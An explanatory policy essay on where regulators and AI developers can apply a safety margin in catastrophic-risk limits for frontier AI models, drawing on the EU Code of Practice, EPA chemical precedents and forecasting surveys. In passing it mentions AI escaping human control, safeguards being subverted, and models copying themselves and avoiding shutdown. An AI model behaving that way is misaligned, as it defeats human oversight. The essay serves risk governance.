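# Where to apply a conservatism margin in AI catastrophe risk limits

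## What is a conservatism margin, and where can it enter an AI risk limit?

A conservatism margin is an allowance for error that makes a safety rule stricter than the best estimate alone would require. For example, engineers routinely choose lift cables that can hold many times the expected load, because the steel may have a flaw and the calculation may be wrong.

Regulators and companies face a similar choice with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack, or escape human control. A rule that keeps this risk acceptable has to compare an uncertain estimate of the risk a particular model poses with a chosen limit on the risk people will accept. Rule-makers can apply the margin to the estimate or to the limit. They can also apply it earlier, to the level of model ability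 at which safeguards become compulsory. Where they apply it affects who controls the margin and which errors it covers.

### From a test score to a decision

A limit on catastrophic risk sits near the end of a chain of reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory protocols, and record a test result.
2. From the result they infer a capability: what the model could do for a determined user outside the test.
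3. A risk model traces the path from that capability to harm. It covers who would try, what else they would need, and which safeguards stand in the way.
4. Working through the risk model, assessors arrive at a risk estimate, the probability that the model leads to a defined catastrophe in a defined period.
5. They compare the estimate with a risk limit.
6. The developer goes ahead, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or stops.

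Each step adds its own error. A test can understate what a model could do with better prompting or tools, a shortfall that evaluators call the elicitation gap. The step from capability to harm is even less certain. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, suggests tests for each major risk but warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to a capacity for real-world harm.

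*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives the fullest treatment of the later steps. It offers several reasons why the probability is so hard to estimate. Past incidents supply little data, so assessors rely on modelling and expert judgment. Nobody has the whole risk model in one place either, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on how many malicious actors exist and what they can do.

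### Risk limits and capability triggers

A risk limit is the highest probability of catastrophe that a company or regulator will accept. Some writers call it a tolerance. Koessler and colleagues call it a risk threshold. One of their examples, with the numbers left blank, caps how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage.

A capability trigger (or capability threshold) is a level of model ability that requires safeguards, a pause or further assessment. METR's template has one for hacking, which takes effect when a model can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The definition doesn't include a probability of catastrophe, and an evaluator can check it with little more than a set of tasks and a record of how long experts take to complete them.

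Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are more principled than capability triggers because limits refer directly to the harm that society cares about. A capability is only a proxy for harm, and a company may set a trigger on a harmless capability. Limits for different dangers can also use the same units. Without that common scale, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk estimate it got is acceptable.

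The main objections to risk limits concern the risk estimates they depend on. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues judged these estimates too unreliable for a strict decision rule and noted that a limit gives the developer a reason to estimate low. Because capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of catastrophic risk, they recommended that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability triggers, and then decide mainly by the triggers.

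In practice this means running part of the chain ahead of time. The company (or, better, a regulator) picks a limit. Analysts build risk models, probably starting with a few key scenarios because nobody can list every path to harm. They then look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. That level becomes the trigger, and the day-to-day question is then whether a model has reached it.

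This is sensible advice, but someone still has to judge how likely a catastrophe would be at a given capability. That judgment is now made once, before the model exists, and any error in it becomes part of the trigger, where it is harder to see. Koessler and colleagues seem aware of this, because they want limits to inform the choice of trigger without dictating it. They think a company could reasonably keep a trigger that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This gives companies a lot of discretion. They would also give limits a less binding role in individual decisions, where exceeding one might require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests.

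By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each chosen to use capability triggers in their published safety policies. Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. (OpenAI defined its "risk thresholds" by capability.) The companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less often how likely that was.

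### What limits look like elsewhere

Older industries do publish numerical risk limits, and Koessler and colleagues collected many of them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about three such failures in a million years.

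British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In many industries, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators set very different limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for events with 1,000 deaths, in which the acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion. The most lenient limit was a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, which treated 1 in 10,000 a year as the point where risk becomes unacceptable. The strictest was a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels. The limits in these two wealthy European countries differ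 by a factor of 100,000, though they cover different activities.

Numerical limits for AI are rare, and the few that exist can be far looser than those in industries such as nuclear power. METR's template quotes, as an illustration, another proposed framework's limit of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The comparison with nuclear plants is rough because the harms differ, but 10% a year is not conservative by the standards of those industries.

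### Three places for the margin

The example used from here on has invented figures. Suppose that a regulator sets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a defined catastrophe, and a developer estimates its new model's risk at 3 in 100,000 a year. On these figures, the model passes, with an estimate a little under a third of the limit.

Suppose the regulator does not trust the estimate to be that accurate and wants a margin of a factor of k = 10. The regulator can apply it at three points in the chain.

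- On the estimate (step 4). The assessors multiply the developer's figure by ten, which gives 3 in 10,000 a year. That is three times the limit, and the model fails.
- On the limit (step 5). The regulator divides the limit by ten, to 1 in 100,000 a year, and leaves the developer's figure alone. The model fails here too.
- On the capability trigger, which draws its line back at step 2. If the risk model implies that danger begins at a certain level of ability, the rule takes effect at some lower level. The distance between the two levels is the buffer.

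The buffer differs from the other two because the factor k cannot be applied to a trigger until someone has specified how fast the risk rises with ability. A probability can be divided by ten, but "a tenth as capable" has no settled meaning. The developer's 3 in 100,000 also plays no direct part, because the test is only whether the model has reached the trigger.

The yearly period is also a choice. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months as a convenient window for AI because it matches the business cycle, but they point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. The harm would then fall outside the window, so a limit can look strict simply because its period is short.

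Koessler and colleagues put their "margin of safety" in the limit. A rule can mistakenly block an acceptable model, which wastes its benefits, or allow an unacceptable one. They argue that the more a society fears the second mistake, the lower it should set the limit, and that the margin should be wider where the harm is grave and irreversible. On their account, lowering the limit guards against both setting it too high in the first place and underestimating the risk.

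Some regulators already build extra caution for large accidents into their limits. The Dutch nuclear rule caps the yearly probability of an accident that kills ten people at 1 in 100,000, and the cap falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. It is 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand.

When a regulator sets the limit, putting the margin in the limit means the regulator also chooses the margin. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the limit, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the companies, and companies have weaker incentives to protect them. European law has so far not given regulators this role.

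### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared a voluntary code on how to meet those duties, and companies that sign it can show they comply with the Act by following the code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the part on safety and security.

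That part, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to use a margin. Under Measure 4.1, a company must write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also use risk estimates or other metrics. These tiers are effectively capability triggers. The company then applies its criteria to each risk, "incorporating a safety margin".

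The margin has to be appropriate for the risk in question, and it has to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of the risk may change. The example in the text is a model whose capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be off. Here the text names under-elicitation, meaning tests that fail to draw out what the model can do, along with the track record of similar assessments.
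- Safeguards may not hold, because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The list is good, and it covers errors at most steps in the chain. Under-elicitation is an error in reading the test result, later improvement makes the inferred capability outdated, and a broken safeguard changes the risk model. An allowance at one point in the chain could in principle cover all of these, but only if someone had worked out how large each error might be and how the errors combine. Measure 4.1 contains no method for doing that.

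It also doesn't contain a number. The chapter's glossary has no entry for "safety margin", and it defines "appropriate" as essentially whatever is suitable and necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. A tenfold factor would be allowed, and a twofold one might be too, if the company could justify it. For some companies a factor would not make sense, because Measure 3.4 lets signatories state the probability and severity of harm in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied.

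The text also leaves open where to apply the margin. It ties the margin to applying the criteria, the comparison at step 5, and a company could honestly claim to have incorporated one there by raising its estimate, lowering its limit, or acting at a lower level of capability. For the four risks that the chapter singles out (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), the rest of Measure 4.1 requires capability tiers but makes probabilities optional. A company that leaves probabilities out of its tiers has no numerical limit to divide by ten, so its margin will probably have to be a buffer or a cautious reading of the test results.

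METR's template, which shows how a company might handle this, repeats the three uncertainties almost word for word and calls for margins that are "appropriate for each systemic risk", again without giving a size. Its summary mentions the margins under both evaluation methods and decision-making, and a later section includes them in the test for whether a new model is about as safe as an older one. A company that copied the template could therefore put its margin almost anywhere, though METR does not present it as an ideal framework.

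Under Measure 7.2, each signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report justifying why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Companies publicly release only a summary, and only where publication is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

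### Guidance from the AI Office

The AI Office could settle the matter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code says that the Office may issue guidance to clarify the code's concepts and will review the code at least every two years. As of early December 2026, we know of no published guidance on how large the safety margin should be or where to apply it.

The Commission has explained other parts of the chapter. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, covers how to interpret Commitment 8, the rules on who inside a company answers for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. No similar report on Commitment 4, which contains the margin, has surfaced so far. The signatories also meet with the Office in a taskforce. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and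 copyright obligations* (2026), its July 2026 session dealt with monitoring models after release and with clauses that let a company relax its rules when a competitor deploys something unsafe. That summary does not mention margins.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from October 2026, says providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Some of its proposals would need new guidance or a revised code.

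Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Commission is enforcing against definitions that providers still partly write for themselves, and that companies do not have to disclose that these definitions are choices. The safety margin is a partial exception, because the Office receives its details under Measure 7.2. The Office can then ask a signatory why it chose a factor of two, but it has no published figure of its own to compare with the answer.

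## Is inflating the estimate the same as tightening the limit?

For one estimate and one limit, yes. Let p be the risk estimate, T the risk limit and k the factor, a fixed positive number. A regulator who inflates the estimate approves the model only if

kp ≤ T.

Dividing both sides by k gives

p ≤ T/k,

which is the rule with a tightened limit. Dividing by a positive number keeps an inequality pointing the same way, and multiplying by k again gets back to the first line, so each rule implies the other. No value of p passes one and fails the other.

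Under both versions, the model in the running example exceeds the limit by a factor of three, and the developer has to get its estimate down to 1 in 100,000 before the model passes.

Inflating the estimate by a factor k and tightening the limit by the same factor are equally strict, provided that the developer doesn't respond by reporting less risk than it believes or by choosing assumptions because they lower the estimate. The two placements differ in other ways when one limit covers several risks, when people reuse the estimate, when it matters who controls the factor, and when the probabilities are large.

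### Two precedents from chemical regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used both placements, for different kinds of harm.

For poisons that do not cause cancer, the EPA assumes that the body can tolerate some dose with essentially no ill effect. Toxicologists look for that dose in experiments, usually on animals. The highest dose that produces no significant harmful effect is called the "no-observed-adverse-effect level". The EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains how assessors divide this level by a series of uncertainty factors to get the reference dose, a daily intake likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime.

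Assessors use a standard factor of ten for differences in sensitivity between people, and another ten each if the data come from animals, if the study was short, and if even the lowest dose on record did some harm. They can then adjust the product for the general quality of the evidence.

The document's example is an invented 90-day rat study with a no-effect level of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Three of the tenfold factors apply, giving 1,000, which the assessors reduce to 800 because the study used as many as 250 animals per dose group. The reference dose is 5/800, or about 0.006. People would take in 0.01, which is 1.6 times the reference dose.

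EPA then makes the comparison the other way, dividing the no-effect level by the expected intake. The result is 500 and should be at least 800, so the margin falls short by the same factor of 1.6. One could also multiply the intake by 800 and compare the result, 8, with the no-effect level of 5. This gives 1.6 too, because the calculations are algebraically equivalent.

Cancer is different because regulators have often assumed that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk. Assessors then have no safe dose to divide, so they have to estimate a probability. They multiply a person's daily intake by a "slope factor", the added lifetime risk of cancer per unit of dose. According to EPA's *Basic Information about the Integrated Risk Information System*, the slope factor is an upper bound that approximates a 95% confidence limit. The risk estimate is therefore already conservative when assessors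 compare it with a limit. RAIS, an online calculator for contaminated sites hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, flags cancer risks above 1 in a million in orange and above 1 in 10,000 in red.

Toxicologists face the same technical doubts with ordinary poisons and carcinogens, such as whether rats are a good guide to people. They account for these doubts by tightening the limit for ordinary poisons and inflating the estimate for carcinogens, mostly because of what they can measure in each case. These precedents show that both placements are workable, but not which is better for AI.

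### Several risks under one limit

Suppose the limit of 1 in 10,000 covers two routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack and a biological weapon. It is easier to count in chances per million a year, so that the limit is 100 and the developer's total estimate is 30. Suppose also that the evidence on cyberattacks is fairly good and the evidence on biology is poor. The regulator chooses a factor of 2 for the cyber estimate and 10 for the biological one, and the rule becomes

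k₁p₁ + k₂p₂ ≤ T.

(Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance that at least one of the two happens, but at this size the error is negligible.)

Now compare two models with the same total:

| Chances per million a year | Cyber | Biological | Plain total | Total with factors of 2 and 10 | Against a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27 | 3 | 30 | 84 | Passes |
| Model B | 3 | 27 | 30 | 276 | Fails |

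Any single tightened limit on the total will either pass both models or fail both. If the regulator divides the limit by ten, both fail. Model A passes only if the tightened limit is at least 30, and then Model B passes too, although almost all of its estimate is close to guesswork.

The regulator could instead give each danger its own limit, as toxicologists give each chemical its own reference dose. Suppose it splits the 100 equally, then divides the cyber half by 2 and the biological half by 10, giving limits of 25 and 5. Model B fails, as it should, but so does Model A, because its cyber estimate of 27 is just over 25. Separate limits can reflect the quality of the evidence for each danger, but they fix in advance how much of the total each danger may use.

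US space regulators moved in the opposite direction, from separate limits to a combined one. As Koessler and colleagues recount, rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, about the same total. A regulator who distrusted only the toxic-release estimates could once have tightened that limit alone, but would now have to inflate those estimates or tighten the combined limit, which also restricts debris and blast. The EU code of practice, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to find both each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin.

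Tying the factor to the quality of the evidence also gives developers an incentive to produce better evidence. One reason EPA mentions for adding a factor when the data on a chemical are incomplete is that it encourages others to produce the missing studies. An AI developer with a tenfold factor on its biological risk estimate could run a careful trial of how much the model helps novices, then ask for a factor of five. If the regulator has instead tightened the limit for everyone, the trial helps the developer only if it lowers the estimate.

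Structural engineers apply safety factors to both the load and the strength. Under the Eurocodes, the European design standards, a designer typically multiplies the building's own weight by 1.35 and the less predictable load of people and furniture by 1.5. The designer also divides the strength of the concrete by 1.5 and the strength of the reinforcing steel by only 1.15, because concrete varies more. The design passes if the increased loads stay within the reduced strength.

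### Reusing the number

People rarely use a risk estimate for only one decision. The developer's 3 in 100,000 might also go into a ranking of dangers, a judgment about whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and a public report. If someone has already multiplied it by ten, every later user gets the inflated figure, perhaps without knowing it.

The classic case against inflating risk estimates is *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article about health regulation by the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser. Suppose that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. If B's true risk is 1 unit, the official figures are 4 for A and 10 for B. Regulators will crack down on B. If the two are substitutes, such as competing pesticides, people will switch to A and the total risk will go up.

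A uniform factor of ten would have preserved the ranking. The ranking changed because the factors differed, but those differences also allowed the regulator to separate Model A from Model B. An assessor who uses different factors needs to keep the original estimates as well.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a case where this nearly affected a decision. In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead in petrol, and critics objected that this would increase benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating linearly from workers who breathed several hundred parts per million to a public that breathed a few parts per billion. Its lead estimate counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near current levels. Comparing the two estimates therefore meant comparing a near-worst case for benzene with something like a minimum for lead. The lead rule survived,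 partly because even the inflated benzene figure was small, at fewer than four cancers a year from service stations.

Inflating the estimate distorts cost-benefit analysis even more, because the analysis depends on the size of the risks as well as their order. In the running example, a safeguard that halves the risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion would save $15 million a year in expected losses on the developer's estimate and $150 million on the inflated one. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worth its price only on the inflated estimate. A regulator may still have good reasons to buy it, but it should know that it is paying extra for caution.

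Readers may also learn to discount inflated estimates, with different readers discounting by different amounts. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected policymakers to do this once they noticed that assessors always overstated risks. But in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. If the director was right, some supposedly inflated figures were closer to the truth than their critics thought.

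Tightening the limit keeps the margin out of the estimate but makes the limit misleading. The public might read 1 in 100,000 as the risk society has decided to accept, when society actually accepted 1 in 10,000 and added a tenfold margin for doubt about the estimate. Toxicology had this problem before 1993. EPA reports that many people, including officials, treated the old "acceptable daily intake" as a sharp line between safe and unsafe, while most toxicologists regarded it as a crude estimate that could be off by a factor of ten. Scientists in different programmes sometimes chose different factors and so published different intakes for the same chemical. Outsiders could mistake this honest disagreement about evidence for a policy choice and accuse the scientists of tampering with the science.

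The agency responded by using two numbers. The reference dose is part of the scientific assessment. The "regulatory dose" is the level officials set under a particular law after weighing costs, benefits and feasibility, and one chemical can have several regulatory doses.

### Who sets the factor, and who can see it

Developers tend to set the margin when it is applied by inflating the estimate, because they usually do the estimating, while regulators tend to set it when it is applied by tightening the limit. But a regulator could order every developer to multiply its estimate by ten, and a company could set both the limit and its margin under the EU code, which has companies write their own acceptance criteria.

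An explicit factor of ten is easy to see and argue about, but caution built into the assumptions is much harder to find, and it multiplies. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent quantities, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the final figure is 32 times too high, a margin nobody chose. They also cite an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which two plausible values for each of three inputs moved the risk estimate by a factor of 35,000. At the time, they say, the head of the EPA rarely saw the most likely estimate or the range, only the upper bound.

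AI risk models also multiply several quantities together. If a cautious analyst doubles each of five quantities and the regulator then applies its factor of ten, the total margin is a factor of 320. A developer might reasonably complain about this, but it might also quietly adjust the quantities in the opposite direction. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the quantities were raised or lowered.

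A margin built into the limit can also go unnoticed. If a regulator publishes only "1 in 100,000", without saying that it started from 1 in 10,000, a developer may add its own factor of ten. The running example would then compare 3 in 10,000 with 1 in 100,000, putting the model 30 times over the limit, with a combined factor of 100. RAIS warns of the same kind of mistake with the factors that convert related carcinogens to a common scale. It makes little difference whether analysts apply them to the measured concentration or the toxicity value, as long as they don't apply them to both.

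The simplest protection is to report the plain estimate, the factor and the original limit separately. The EU code comes fairly close to requiring this for companies that produce numerical estimates. In the Future of Life Institute's text, the report that describes the safety margins to the AI Office must also include the risk estimates.

### Large probabilities

Multiplying a probability by ten can give a number above 1. If an assessor puts a risk at 0.2, the inflated estimate is 2, which isn't a probability. The approval rule still gives the right verdict, since 2 is above any limit, but an analyst can't use 2 as a probability in further calculations. Tightening the limit instead avoids this problem because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

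Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are usually small enough to avoid this problem. It is more likely to arise inside the risk model, where a 20% chance that a safeguard fails would be ordinary.

One fix is to multiply the odds instead of the probability. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 2.5, which convert back to a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. For the developer's 3 in 100,000, this method gives 2.999 in 10,000 rather than 3 in 10,000, so it makes almost no difference for small risks. Inflating the estimate is still equivalent to tightening the limit if the regulator divides the odds of the limit by ten.

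Cancer assessors have long faced this problem. RAIS uses the simple product of intake and slope factor only for risks below 0.01. Above that, it uses the "one-hit" equation, in which the risk is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the simple product. For x = 2 this gives 0.86, compared with 0.71 from the odds. The choice of method therefore matters for large probabilities, and a rule would have to specify one.

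The other repair is to drop the multiplier and use an upper percentile. Assessors give a range for the risk, and the rule uses a figure such as the one they are 95% sure the true risk does not exceed. An upper percentile can't go above 1, and the margin widens automatically when the evidence is poor. How wide the margin should be depends on how far estimates tend to be from the true risk.

The slope factor is roughly this kind of bound, and its history shows two drawbacks. First, the implied factor is hard to predict. Nichols and Zeckhauser found that using the 95% limit usually gave an estimate two or three times the best statistical fit, but occasionally one several orders of magnitude higher. Second, adding 95% bounds doesn't generally give a 95% bound on the total. EPA's *Total Cancer Risk* adds the risks from all the carcinogens at a site. If each figure is a 95% bound and the errors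 are independent, the sum will usually be well above a 95% bound on the total, because the errors rarely all go the same way. With AI the errors are probably not independent, since weak testing would understate several dangers at once, so the sum may be less excessive than it would be with independent errors.

### The case for each placement

The best argument for putting the margin in the limit is that caution is a choice about values and should be presented as one. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to a school system that cares most about its weakest pupils. The system should give more weight to those pupils' progress, rather than overstate how well their reading programme works. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have scientists report several estimates with the likelihood of each, and have officials act on the average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance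 that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. That is already almost twice the most likely value, because the average includes the bad case, weighted by its likelihood.

Nichols and Zeckhauser apply the same reasoning to the view that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths. They were very sceptical of this view, but argued that even if it is true, it does not justify inflating the probability of the accident. A regulator who holds the view can instead set a lower limit for large accidents, as the Dutch nuclear rule does.

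The best argument for putting the margin on the estimate also starts by separating facts from values, but reaches the opposite conclusion. How much danger people will accept in return for the benefits of AI does not depend on how good this year's hacking tests are. If the limit includes a margin for technical doubt, the regulator has to loosen it whenever the tests improve, and will seem to be accepting more danger when it is only better informed. If the margin is on the estimate, the limit can stay at 1 in 10,000 for decades while the factor multiplying the estimate shrinks from ten to five to two. Evaluators, who know most about the errors, would also have to justify that factor.

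This second argument seems right about the part of the margin that corrects for likely error, but not all of k is technical. Koessler and colleagues count how cautious to be under great uncertainty among the value judgments that a limit involves. Two people can agree on how wrong an estimate might be and still disagree about how much benefit to give up for protection against the worst case.

A regulator can split the margin between the estimate and the limit without changing how strict the rule is. Suppose the factor of ten consists of a factor of five for errors in the estimate and a factor of two for a special dislike of catastrophe. The estimate then rises from 3 to 15 in 100,000, and the limit falls from 10 to 5 in 100,000. The model's estimated risk is three times the limit, just as it would be if the regulator applied the whole factor of ten to either number.

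## How much protection does a tenfold factor buy when estimates span orders of magnitude?

The protection depends on how far off the estimate is likely to be. Multiplying the developer's estimate by ten covers nearly every error if the true risk is usually within a factor of three of that estimate, but the margin is too small almost a third of the time if the developer is often off by a factor of a hundred. True risk here means the probability assessors would give if they knew everything relevant about the model, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it.

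### Measuring errors in powers of ten

People who estimate small probabilities tend to be wrong by a multiple, so it helps to measure their errors in orders of magnitude. If a developer reports a risk of 3 in 100,000, the true risk could be ten times higher or ten times lower. Both errors are one order of magnitude, although the true risk is 27 in 100,000 above the estimate in the first case and only 2.7 in 100,000 below it in the second.

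Let s be the typical error on this scale. About two-thirds of the time, the true risk lies within s powers of ten of the estimate. In the running example, s = 1 would mean a two-thirds chance that the true risk is between 3 in a million and 3 in 10,000. The remaining one-third chance is split equally between higher and lower values.

To calculate with this, assume that the logarithm of the true risk follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the estimate at its centre and a standard deviation of s. The true risk then has what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. If p is the estimate and Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve,

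true risk = p × 10^(sZ).

Multiplying the estimate by k covers the true risk when 10^(sZ) ≤ k, or equivalently when Z ≤ log₁₀(k)/s. The probability of this is Φ(log₁₀(k)/s), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. For k = 10, the probability is Φ(1/s). To be 95% sure of covering the true risk, the regulator needs a factor of 10^(1.645s), because Φ(1.645) ≈ 0.95.

| Spread s | Typical error | Chance that a factor of ten is enough | Factor for 95% cover | The developer's 3 in 100,000 times that factor |
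|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times | 98% | 7 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 times | 84% | 44 | 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 times | 69% | 1,950 | 6 in 100 |

The fourth column grows quickly because s is in the exponent, so doubling the spread squares the factor.

With no margin, a model that just passes has an estimated risk equal to the limit of 1 in 10,000, and there is a 50% chance that its true risk is over the limit, whatever s is. With a tenfold margin, a model that just passes has an estimate of 1 in 100,000, and the chance that its true risk is over the limit falls to 2% if s is 0.5, 16% if s is 1, and 31% if s is 2.

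For the developer's actual figure of 3 in 100,000, the chance that the model's true risk is over the limit is 15%, 30% or 40% for the same three spreads.

These figures apply only if errors are equally likely in either direction. If the developer's estimates were typically three times too low, then at s = 1 a factor of ten would cover the true risk 70% of the time instead of 84%. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the whole risk argument is wrong.

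### The average is higher than the middle

The estimate in this calculation is a median, so the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. But the overall chance of a catastrophe is the mean of the possible risk values, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose the true risk is either 3 in a million or 3 in 10,000, with equal probability. The developer's figure of 3 in 100,000 is midway between them in powers of ten, but their average is about 1.5 in 10,000, five times as high.

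For the lognormal distribution, the ratio is

mean / median = exp((s ln 10)²/2).

If X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then e^X has a median of 1 and a mean of e^(σ²/2). A spread of s powers of ten corresponds to σ = s ln 10, so the ratio of the mean to the median is about 1.9 when s is 0.5 and about 14 when s is 1.

At s = 1, the expected risk in the running example is about 4 in 10,000, or four times the limit. Multiplying the developer's median by ten gives only 3 in 10,000, which is still below the expected risk, though the regulator may think the margin is generous. The inflated figure covers the true risk 84% of the time, but in the other 16% of cases the true risk can be high enough to pull the expected risk above that figure. The expected risk is more than ten times the median whenever s is above about 0.93.

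At s = 2, the formula gives a ratio of about 40,000 and an expected risk of 1.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. The distribution therefore needs a cap at 1, with every higher value counted as certainty. The expected risk is then about 2.3%, roughly 780 times the developer's figure.

The 780 deserves limited weight, because about half of that 2.3% comes from the top 1.2% of the distribution, where the cap sets the probability of catastrophe to 1. Few people who put a model's risk at 3 in 100,000 would also say there is a 1.2% chance that it is certain to cause a catastrophe within a year. When s is large, the mean depends mostly on the shape of the tail, which nobody can check. For a regulator, an s of 2 is mainly evidence that the estimate is a poor basis for a decision.

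For smaller spreads, a rule has to specify whether developers report a median or a mean. If the developer's 3 in 100,000 were a mean and s were 1, the median would be 14 times lower, and a factor of ten would cover the true risk about 98% of the time.

### How much do forecasters disagree?

With no AI catastrophes to check estimates against, one substitute for measuring s is to see how far informed people disagree.

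In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

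In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

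The two medians differ by a factor of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Ten times the sceptics' figure is 1.2%, which is still only about a seventeenth of the concerned group's. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the medians come to about 1.6 in 100,000 a year and 3 in 1,000 a year, and the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between them. The comparison is loose, because the forecasts cover all AI and the limit applies to one model. Still, a regulator who used these estimates without a margin could find the risk either below or above the limit, depending on which group they asked.

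Some of the disagreement is about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other very severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A yearly limit is very sensitive to disagreement about timing.

More evidence might narrow the gap, but probably not soon. One of the best questions the participants found that would be answered by 2030 was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

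Track records don't settle whether a regulator should trust the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts gave 24.6%. The experts' better showing on AI is some reason to take their worries seriously. Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a forecaster's view of long-run risk.

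High estimates are still common among people who build these systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers who put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

### Two ways to misread a survey

The intervals in a forecasting survey can be mistaken for a measure of s. In the comments on the tournament announcement, one reader noticed that the top of the 95% intervals for extinction risk was only two to five times the bottom. Another explained that these intervals describe where the group's median lies and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, even if none of them learns anything. A regulator who mistook it for s would choose a factor that was much too small.

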